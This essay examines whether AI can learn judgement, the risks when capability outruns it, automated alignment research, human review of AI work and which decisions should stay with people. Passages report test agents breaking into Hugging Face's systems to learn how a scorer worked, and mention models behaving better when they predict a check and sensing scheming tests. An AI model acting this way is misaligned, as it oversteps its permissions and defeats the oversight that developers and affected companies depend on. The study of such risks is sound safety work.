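People often judge well about things they have never felt, though experience helps. A male midwife will never be in labour, but he can learn when to call a surgeon from what women tell him and from how births turn out. Mastroianni could reply that the midwife has felt other kinds of pain, while a computer has felt none. That difference might explain why models write badly about heartbreak, but it doesn't show that no machine could give good advice about it. We also can't rule out that some future machine will have feelings.

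The evidence about writing is also less clear when readers don't know who wrote what. In Zhong and colleagues' blind review, reviewers judged 86 per cent of the AI proposals and 39 per cent of the human papers to be AI-generated, so the models seem to have a recognisable manner. But the proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, although reviewers thought them less likely to succeed. This is a sample of only 16 proposals, and research proposals aren't essays, but it suggests that prose can sound like a machine's and still contain a good idea.

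There may also be more than two kinds of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, in combinations that don't follow the human pattern. AI systems' success at forecasting and fundraising fits this view better than it fits Mastroianni's division, because both tasks involve vague problems but have measurable results.

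People have often been wrong about what machines would never do. Strong players of the board game Go often can't explain why a move is good, and many people expected it to be a long time before programs had the necessary intuition. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Mastroianni accepts that AI has overcome earlier barriers, but he thinks this one is different.

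He may be right that Go is a poor precedent. The rules determine who has won, so AlphaGo could play against itself a huge number of times and get a reliable result from every game. Its success shows that a machine can have something like intuition, but only where a perfect verifier exists, which is where Wei's law would predict success. People also tend to remember failed predictions and forget those that have held up so far.

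Even so, claim 1 has little support. The human brain is a physical system that judges, so anyone who thinks no machine could do the same needs to say which of the brain's features a machine could never share. That feature might be experience, but then they would also need to show that good decisions depend on it. A single machine would refute the claim if its decisions, across many subjects and over many years, turned out at least as well as those of good human judges in the same position, but no machine has done this yet.

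### Whether people learn judgement without a verifier

One reply to Claim 2, which relies on the lack of feedback, is that people lack it too. The engineers who planned the first Moon landing had not practised on earlier ones. A founder can build a large company without first building a thousand others and being graded on each. People have good judgement without a verifier for every kind of decision, so good judgement can't require one.

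The reply is right that nobody needs an answer key to learn judgement. But people do get feedback, even if nobody designed it, and this weakens the reply.

Human judgement comes partly from evolution, which gave people brains that care about pain and reputation and can learn from a few examples. Natural selection resembles outcome-based training, because animals that left more descendants passed on more of their genes, however well or badly they reasoned. If people have good judgement, a process that depended only on outcomes helped to produce it, which is a strong reason to think outcome-based training could do so too. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and it selected for having descendants rather than for wisdom.

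Culture passes on feedback that other people received. A child who hears that her uncle lost money he lent to a gambler can learn from it without losing any herself. Language models can read many such stories.

People also live with the results of their decisions. A manager who hires a charming but lazy head of marketing will eventually notice that there are no new customers. A developer could train a model on similar results, such as whether a business still had customers a year later, but collecting enough of them would take a long time.

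Getting feedback from outcomes would also be dangerous for some decisions. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses tasks that may lack safe feedback of this kind. For example, a government shouldn't give an AI system control of an army just to find out whether the system can be trusted with it.

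The reply also assumes that people's judgement is good even where their feedback is poor, which is doubtful. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies of peer review, in which reviewers' agreement averaged 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 researchers predicted which of two competing ideas from their own areas had worked better in experiments. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

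So experienced researchers may have acquired less judgement than the reply assumes. If so, people are a weaker example of learning without a verifier, but a model also wouldn't have to be very good to match them.

### Old records as feedback

Developers can train a model on feedback that has already been recorded instead of waiting ten years for it. Wen and colleagues took pairs of methods from published AI papers and used the experimental results to determine which method was better. Without special training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as guessing. After they trained it on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool to search the earlier literature, it picked the better method in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs that human researchers also judged, the model got 29 right and the researchers' majority vote got 22. That comparison is small, but the model also scored 63.6 per cent on unpublished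 ideas.

The same approach can work when feedback takes years to arrive. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They used GRPO to train models to pick the more cited paper from titles and abstracts. This raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6. The Qwen model did just as well on papers from the year after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved on physics papers, from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent.

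Predicting citations is different from having good ideas, so Tong and colleagues used a smaller trained judge to train another model to propose research. The judge compared each idea in a group with all the others, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. In 81.5 per cent of cases, a majority of three leading AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version. The figure was still 73.0 per cent when the rewards came from a judge that had not learned from citations, so the citations account for only a small part of the improvement. Nobody has tested whether the ideas work.

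Gong and colleagues trained models on publication records to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a study, given a short account of its question and theory. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In management research, the best single trained model was right 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for the majority vote of a panel of journal editors and editorial board members, and an average of 31.1 per cent for 11 frontier models.

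These results weaken the argument from long feedback loops, but each relies on a proxy. Papers on fashionable subjects get more citations, and a model that perfectly predicted journal tiers would repeat editors' mistakes. The comparison is also a little unfair to the experts, who saw no methods or results, while the journals had judged whole papers. An expert could rightly admire an idea that a good journal had rejected because the study was badly done. Wen and colleagues used the firmest standard, but it only shows which method scored higher, not whether the problem was worth solving. Old records are least useful for decisions unlike any that people have made before.

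Pretraining draws on a much larger record, including court rulings, reviews, memoirs and arguments about what to do, so a model is trained on far more recorded human judgement than anyone could read in a lifetime. This may partly explain why training on outcomes worked so well for GPT-4.1. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent, and Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 had an advantage in reasoning and knowledge of recent research.

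Reed thinks most of this text is the wrong kind of data, because it describes tasks without recording how anyone did them. He says Claude writes compelling advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary rather than games. He makes an exception for coding, because the text there is the work itself.

The same exception should cover some kinds of judgement. A court ruling contains the legal reasoning itself, or at least the part the judge was willing to publish, rather than an observer's description of it. Reed's objection is stronger for running a company, where people make many of the important choices in conversation and don't write them down. Even a good record of a decision often leaves out how it turned out. This sort of learning may also have a limit. *reinforcement learning agency and taste*,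 an online essay, argues that pretraining sets a ceiling that models struggle to get past. If so, a model might absorb a lot of human judgement without becoming much better than the people it learned from.

Claim 2 is probably false as an absolute statement. Training on recorded outcomes has already produced models that beat experts at narrow parts of research judgement. A weaker version survives, which is that training on outcomes can't directly teach judgement that no available outcome reflects. The experiments on transfer left open whether that judgement could still carry over from other training. A model trained only on recorded outcomes would cast doubt on the weaker version if it also chose new research problems well, according to results not used in its training.

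### Later and at greater cost

The most direct evidence that judgement is lagging comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. Most models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other benchmarks.

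Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points because the test has only 92 pairs. Even that many were hard to collect. Researchers' estimated agreement was 53 per cent when they scored proposals alone. It rose to 68 per cent after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. It reached 77 per cent when Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs with similar scores. A developer would need an enormous amount of researchers' time to collect as many reliable comparisons of proposals as there were arithmetic problems in Egashira and colleagues' study.

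It is less clear how fast the gap is closing. Zhong and colleagues found that models stayed well below the human level at matching researchers' ideas, even when they generated up to 17 times as many proposals. Newer models did no better, with the four released in 2026 reaching 14 per cent of the human level and the two trained before 2026 reaching about 26 per cent. But Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, matched the most ideas and got the lowest ratings from reviewers, averaging 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from July 2026, averaged 46.9, not far below the human papers' 49.5. The ratings are probably the better guide to quality, but they may overstate the progress, because Llama 4 Scout was a weak model to start from and the other newer models scored lower than DeepSeek's.

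Progress can also be hard to see when people only ask whether an attempt succeeded. In the August 2026 test, for example, 12 models tried to recreate the same experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. A simple image classifier acts as a judge and has to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels. One argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and each searches ahead for its best move, as a chess program does. Each model had to write the code for both the judge and the game.

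The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts. GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-3.5 could define the classifier but made serious mistakes in the rest. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search, in one attempt out of three. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar help its opponent. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and by GPT-5.6 all three succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but a count of successes alone would have shown almost nothing for years and then a sudden jump.

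A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a model meets each requirement independently with probability q, it meets all 14 with probability q¹⁴. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 is a big improvement, but it leaves the chance of meeting all 14 below 1 per cent. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.97 increases that chance from 23 to 65 per cent. A researcher who finds all of a model's ideas useless could similarly fail to notice that they are getting better.

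The task would have looked uncheckable at first, because the models produced almost no good answers for a check to separate from bad ones. In hindsight, the obstacle was the models' ability. The same may be true of some tasks that look uncheckable today.

This is a useful warning against calling a gap permanent, but it comes from one task and provides very little evidence about values. The paper had already established what a correct version looked like, so the researcher could write down 14 requirements that hardly anyone would dispute. The father's children, though, would write different lists for deciding whether he should move. A model that met more of the daughter's requirements would be getting better at agreeing with her. The task was also mostly coding, where models were improving quickly anyway.

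The delay will probably differ a lot between kinds of judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* predicts that AI systems will take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the rest. This seems right, because money can buy more expert graders but can't produce the results of a ten-year research programme this year.

Claim 3 is the best supported of the four. It would be wrong if good judgement developed without much training aimed at it, for instance if models trained almost entirely on maths and code soon matched researchers on tests like *TASTE*. It would also be wrong if present methods couldn't produce good judgement however much companies invested in them. We should start to take claim 2 more seriously if companies spent heavily on expert feedback and real-world practice for several years and blinded experts saw no improvement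 in the models' decisions.

### Decisions with no answer to find

Claim 4 applies to people as much as to machines. Suppose two parents are choosing between Rose and Clara for their baby. An AI system could tell them how popular each name is, predict which one they would be less likely to regret, and warn them off a third name that other children would laugh at. But if they like Rose and Clara equally, there may be no further fact about which name is right for even the wisest person to find, and the parents would just have to pick.

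The claim clearly holds for some choices of this kind, but it is more controversial for moral disagreements. If moral realists are right, a sufficiently good judge might find a true answer to whether the father should move, though there may be no such answer if they are wrong.

No test score could show that claim 4 is false, because a test needs an answer key and the claim is that some decisions don't have one. Evidence could still show that a particular decision does have a right answer. If people with very different values kept reaching the same conclusion after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments, the decision probably has one. They would need to reach that conclusion independently, which will be harder to establish if they have all used the same chatbot.

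Mastroianni's question about how to live a good life probably combines several of these difficulties. A model may answer it badly because it has poor judgement, which better training might fix. But parts of the question may have no answer until a person decides what kind of life she wants. On those parts, people have no better judgement than machines, because there is no right answer yet for either to find.

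## Risks when technical ability outruns judgement

If AI systems acquire good judgement later than technical skill, then for a time they will be able to do much more than anyone knows how to direct well. People could get powerful technologies before they can decide how to use them. AI companies could increase their models' capabilities faster than they learn to make the models safe. People could also end up approving work they cannot check. Any of these could cause large-scale harm, but each depends on assumptions that may be false.

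### Deciding how to use new technology

The worry that technical ability will outrun judgement is older than AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* quotes Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, applies the worry to AI in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He argues that a good long-term future depends on the answers to hard philosophical questions, perhaps including which beings matter morally and what we owe to future people. Humanity could answer them in advance, build AI systems that are good at philosophy, or hold back other technology until people catch up. Dai thinks all three are difficult, so there is a real chance that humanity manages none of them.

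The methods that made AI good at mathematics are hard to apply to philosophy. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, groups philosophy with futurism and some political debate as "conceptual research", where people evaluate ideas mainly by thinking and arguing about them. He thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in these subjects than in the experimental sciences. If people can't reliably recognise good philosophy, they will find it hard to train a model to produce it.

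This argument depends on how fast technology moves relative to deliberation. Suppose a dangerous new technology arrives every 20 years, and people take 10 years to agree on how to control it. Half the time, they have one uncontrolled technology to deal with. Now suppose AI brings a new one every 2 years but also cuts the time people need to agree to 5 years. They then have two or three uncontrolled technologies to deal with at any moment, even though they reach agreement twice as fast.

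The argument also assumes that some early mistakes, such as releasing an engineered virus, can't be reversed the way a country can repeal a bad law on embryo research. And it assumes that people can't wait. If governments could agree to delay the most dangerous technologies, slow deliberation would do much less harm.

AI may speed up deliberation as much as it speeds up technology, which is a good reason to doubt that technical ability will outrun judgement. Carlsmith finds frontier models "decent at philosophy", better than most smart undergraduates, and points out that philosophy doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. Better forecasts could also end some disputes, as they might for the two drug regulators.

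It would be hard to tell whether a model's philosophical help was good enough. A reader can partly judge the arguments it gives, but she won't see an important consideration that it leaves out. Even with excellent advice, a government may need years to persuade its citizens. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up progress in either technology or judgement across a whole society, so the claim that technology will get further ahead is plausible but unproven.

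### Making AI capable and making it safe

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will have to do much of this research. If they speed up the development of more capable AI while safety depends on a few slow human researchers, those researchers probably won't have enough time.

Whether AI systems can do this work safely depends partly on how well people can evaluate it. Research is easiest to evaluate when it aims to improve a single number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Capabilities researchers have many such numbers. Experimental science is harder to evaluate because someone has to decide whether an experiment was interesting and what it showed, but further experiments can correct a bad interpretation. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because it has no number to improve and no experiment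 that can settle whether it is right.

Alignment research includes both tasks whose results can be checked and decisions that need judgement. A researcher can count how often a model complies with harmful requests, or run experiments to find out why it deceives people. But she may also have to decide whether a new kind of system poses a threat that nobody has yet observed, or whether a hundred reassuring experiments are enough to justify releasing the system.

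Capabilities research needs some conceptual thinking too, but mistakes there usually do less harm. As Carlsmith puts it, "The training run fails; you pick yourself up; you try again." For many kinds of work, a company can also wait to pay until the work has succeeded, so it doesn't need to judge the plan beforehand. But if a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous model, the company may not get another attempt. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

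Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe how automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system deliberately sabotages it. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. Some may be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that the test is for scheming.

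Researchers can draw a wrong conclusion even from correct results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests fail independently, it will pass all ten about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). If they all have the same blind spot, it will pass all ten 20 per cent of the time. Researchers who wrongly treated the tests as independent would be far too confident that the model was safe. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one model have done most of the research.

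Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would first automate experimental alignment research, then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual alignment research. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to rediscover them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. A method that works on planted mistakes might still miss mistakes that nobody knows how to plant, but testing it this way would be much better than not testing it.

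### What a target contributes

There is now good evidence that AI systems can do some alignment research. In an August study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tackle ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

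Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore scored 0.5. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

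The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, their leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

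The comparison favours the agents, because the people got one attempt and no results to learn from, while the best automated method was picked from roughly 150. But once the agents had a target, starting from a human researcher's idea gave them no improvement that the experiment could detect.

Setting the target took a lot of human judgement. People had picked the failures, decided what would count as deception, and checked that the benchmarks measured it. When the agents improved scores on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so it mattered how well people had built the target. If a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, an agent has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on those failures would be slow, and safety might improve more slowly than capabilities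 even if it kept improving.

These results weaken the argument that safety must fall behind. Many of the failures that companies face today are measurable, and the agents could save researchers much of the time they spend on those. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model had an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. But the experiments don't show that AI systems can discover which failures to look for, or judge whether a model that passes every test is safe to release. Carlsmith's distinction still holds, although the measurable part of alignment research now looks easier to automate than when he wrote.

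### Approving work that nobody has checked

People could keep the final say over AI systems and still lose control of what they do, if they approve work without understanding it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* explains how this might happen by comparing the cost of doing a task with the cost of checking it. For an AI system, the cost of doing task i is

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C · (A + K_IP))

where H_i is the task's complexity, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private data. The cost for a person to check it is

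c_H(i) = w · t(i) / S

where w is her wage, t(i) is how long the outcome takes to appear, and S is her experience. Ten times as much computing power cuts the first cost to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged. Hiring a checker with twice the experience halves the cost of checking if her wage stays the same, but saves nothing if she earns twice as much.

The model then subtracts the share of tasks that people can afford to check from the share that AI can do more cheaply than people, to get the "measurability gap". This gap can understate the share of tasks that AI does without affordable checks, because the tasks people can check may not all be among those AI can do. If AI can cheaply do 60 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 40 per cent, the gap is 20 points, but the share that AI does without affordable checks could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

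Competition may push companies to use AI for these tasks anyway, especially if other people suffer the consequences of the mistakes. The model predicts that measured output will rise much faster than its real value. This assumes that customers don't notice bad work, or notice it too late. A shop will soon stop paying for a program that miscounts its stock, but a hospital might take years to discover that a program has been recommending slightly worse treatments.

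*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The paper's main estimate of the increase due to AI is smaller, at 1.46 times, and its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

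The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a colleague reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, which implies that the number no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that got an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while people continued to approve about half of all changes without a written comment.

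Yet the company saw no obvious fall in quality. Developers merged almost as large a share of changes as before, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. The lost reviews may never have caught much, but neither measure can establish that. He and colleagues point out that the merge rate means little once review has become more lenient or automatic, and that reversals miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. A sudden collapse in quality looks unlikely, but a slow decline remains possible.

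Evidence on how often public software projects review changes made with AI is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most AI-assisted changes without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open AI research projects reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate for AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes were reviewed less often than people's, but that review of agents' changes was improving. Projects that skipped reviews skipped them much more often for agents' tests than for agents' bug fixes, which suggests that developers were saving their attention for riskier changes.

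Companies can also use AI to check AI output, as this company did. This is a sensible way to catch careless errors, but a checker trained on similar data may miss the same problems as the system it checks.

### People as checkers

Even a person who reviews the work may not provide an independent check, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from about 82 per cent to about 46 per cent.

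Adding a person to a decision does not always improve it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 review, before most of today's agents existed. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses were largest on decisions, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Working together also tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a concern for human oversight of systems that surpass people, although most of the experiments measured accuracy and did not test whether a person could prevent a rare disaster.

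According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied teams doing creative work and found that people working with AI each produced 50 per cent more and wrote better text, but their output became more alike. They also sent their partners 18 per cent fewer social messages than people in all-human teams. If colleagues learn from each other partly through such conversations, a team could become more productive while its members learn less.

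### Where the next reviewers come from

People usually learn to review work by first doing it. A junior programmer who has spent a week on a fault caused by two parts of a program running in the wrong order will look for that fault in other people's code. If AI does the routine work, she may never get that week. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "missing junior loop". In the long run, their model makes experience proportional to

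E^γ · (W + σP)^(1−γ)

where E is time in formal education, W is time spent on practical work, P is time spent on practice such as simulations, and σ measures how realistic the practice is, from 0 to 1. The constant γ sets how much formal education matters. If γ is 0.5 and practical work falls by three quarters with nothing to replace it, experience eventually halves. By the earlier formula, checking then costs twice as much unless wages fall.

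By the same equation, fully realistic practice could replace lost work hour for hour, and half-realistic practice could replace it at two hours for each hour lost. AI could make such practice cheaper and tailor it to the learner. But a junior employee's work covers part of her pay, and somebody would have to fund the time she spent practising instead. Each company would also prefer to hire reviewers a competitor had trained rather than train its own.

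The expected fall in junior jobs has begun to appear. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16 per cent, and an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen puts employment among the most exposed young workers 19 per cent below that of their peers. It will take years to learn whether the next generation of reviewers is worse.

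Experienced people may lose skill sooner. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who examine patients' bowels for growths that could become cancerous. The doctors found such growths in 28 per cent of examinations before they began to use AI, and in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. Other changes in the clinics might explain part of the fall, but we would expect such a fall if the doctors had become less attentive when working without AI.

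### Whether the gap could make AI safer

Some people would welcome AI systems that are very good at technical problems but poor at open-ended judgement. A system trying to take power would have to decide whom to trust, when to act and what its developers would notice, with little chance to practise. If it made these decisions badly, people would be more likely to catch it. A system with no aims of its own might never try to take power. It could design a bridge or prove a theorem when asked, and otherwise do nothing.

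Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that people could get most of the benefits of very advanced AI from many services that each do a limited task. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio suggested building AI systems that model the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. Dale and Saad cite both proposals in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* when they raise the possibility of safer and similarly useful alternatives. On this view, developers who teach AI systems to choose their own projects may be removing a useful safeguard.

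This is a reasonable case for keeping some systems narrow, but a system with poor judgement may still have aims of its own. It can pursue a goal persistently while misjudging what it is allowed to do to reach it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked. That narrow aim was enough to lead to an attack on another company, though it would hardly count as a plan to take power. Habits that models learn from faulty graders could make such behaviour more likely.

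Models can become very good at some dangerous tasks, such as hacking and persuasion, without having good judgement in general, because the results of those tasks can be measured. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents that work for weeks without supervision. Such an agent is much less like a bridge-design program, because it has to make many decisions that its owner never sees.

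Even a system that remained a tool would give its users more power without making them wiser. A government could use it to design a weapon before deciding whether the weapon should exist. If nobody in the government could understand the design, officials might not know what they had approved.

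## Which decisions should stay with people

Officials who approve a design they don't understand have only formal control over it. How much that matters depends on why anyone wanted their approval. There are four main reasons to keep a person in charge of a decision.

1. The AI system judges worse than a person would.
2. The system may judge well, but nobody can confirm that it does.
3. Somebody has to be answerable for the decision.
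4. The people affected have a right to govern themselves.

If AI judgement became excellent and people could demonstrate this, the worries about bad or unconfirmed judgement would disappear. The demonstration matters as much as the excellence, because a hospital would have no good reason to rely on a perfect diagnostic system it couldn't test.

Somebody would still have to answer for an AI system's decisions, but they wouldn't have to make every decision themselves. When a bridge collapses, the families of the dead can demand an explanation, compensation and perhaps a punishment. An AI system might explain the collapse better than any engineer, but it has no money to pay compensation, and it is unclear what punishing it would achieve. A company can answer for the system instead, as it already does for its cranes. Somebody must accept that responsibility and have enough control over the system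 to deserve it.

The right to self-government doesn't depend on how well AI judges. In a New York Times column, published in Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China far more powerful than the United States. In return, Americans would get new medicines, cheap energy and long lives without work, but they could never take control back. Some people would refuse because they don't trust China to deliver. Anyone who would still refuse if the benefits were guaranteed must value control for its own sake.

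People who govern themselves can choose to delegate decisions, as the city council did with its garden plots. The right to self-government requires that people choose which decisions to delegate and be able to take them back, but not that a person make each one.

### Ways of staying in charge

A person can control a system's decisions without making them. If a water company lets an AI system run its treatment works, the managers can set the system's aims, such as how much lead to tolerate and how much to spend on removing it. They can also approve each action in advance, audit a sample of actions afterwards, or keep the power to stop the system and reverse its actions.

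Approving every action gives the closest control, and it makes sense when the system often judges worse than the managers. But it is slow and easily overloads reviewers, as it did at the software company where the number of changes grew faster than the number of people who could review them.

Auditing takes less work. If a share e of the system's decisions are bad and the managers check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one bad decision is

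1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the managers have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad decision if one in 100 is bad, but only a 3 per cent chance if one in 10,000 is. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one decision in a million is bad, they would need about three million checks without finding one. Audits can therefore confirm that a system is generally reliable, but can rarely confirm that it avoids rare disasters. Audits also depend on the managers recognising bad decisions, and on the system not behaving better when it predicts a check.

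Being able to stop a system helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and many actions can't be reversed. A programmer can undo a change to a website in minutes, but a regulator who withdraws a drug can't undo the deaths it has already caused.

People can keep the value-laden part of a decision by setting the aims, provided the aims are specific. If a water utility's managers tell an AI system only to keep the water safe, the system has to decide how much to spend on safety.

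Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the power to intervene. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what a system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. How much oversight Article 14 requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

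The EU AI Act requires people to approve individual decisions in only one situation. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, nobody may act on the match until two qualified people have each confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as hiring and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

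### Proofs and safety-critical code

People don't need to check formal proofs by hand, because a proof assistant does it more reliably, anyone can repeat the check, and people have no right to vote on whether a step is valid. Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, thinks the amount of automation people can benefit from is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". By that standard, formal proofs are well suited to automation, since no verification is more stringent than a proof assistant's. People should still confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, and choose which theorems are worth proving.

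Mathematicians may lose something if they stop working through proofs themselves. Terence Tao worries that AI-assisted proofs lack the side effects of human ones, such as expertise and a record of instructive dead ends (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). Etingof and Gerovitch argue in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that the central challenge is now to preserve and expand people's ability to understand mathematics. These are good reasons to study proofs, but mathematicians can do that after a program has checked them.

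For now, a qualified engineer should approve each change to an insulin pump's software before it is merged, because tests miss faults and a fault can kill. If a manufacturer could show that an AI system let through fewer dangerous faults than its engineers did, and that adding their approval did not make the software any safer, it could reasonably switch to auditing a sample of changes.

The evidence will be hard to get, because a system that made one fatal mistake in every million changes would pass almost any audit. A developer might instead prove that the software never orders more than a set dose, but this would protect patients only if the pump delivers what the software orders. Even if the evidence is excellent, the manufacturer should remain accountable and able to restore the previous version. A regulator should decide how much risk patients have to accept.

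### Drug approval and sentencing

As the two regulators' disagreement showed, better prediction can't determine where to set a drug-approval threshold. People should keep this decision even if AI judgement becomes excellent. The public takes the drugs, so it has a right to decide which risks to accept, through officials it can remove.

An AI system could still show regulators how many patients each threshold would help and harm. Once its estimates had proved reliable, it could also apply the chosen threshold to individual drugs, as long as people could suspend an approval. Regulators might leave part of the decision to patients, since someone who is dying may reasonably accept a risk that nobody should take to treat a headache.

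Sentencing is a harder case. Schneier (2025), in *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, separates fact-based decisions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from judgement-based ones, such as what justice requires. He suggests that once people have worked out the rules, machines could apply them and send the hard cases back to people. This is sensible, but he calls justice "inherently a human quality" without saying why. Sentencing also involves both kinds of question, because whether a man will reoffend is a matter of fact.

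AI would probably sentence more consistently than judges. In 1974 Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 US federal judges the same case files, and the sentences for one extortionist ranged from 3 to 20 years. But judges could achieve much of that consistency with a system that warned them when a sentence was far from the usual one.

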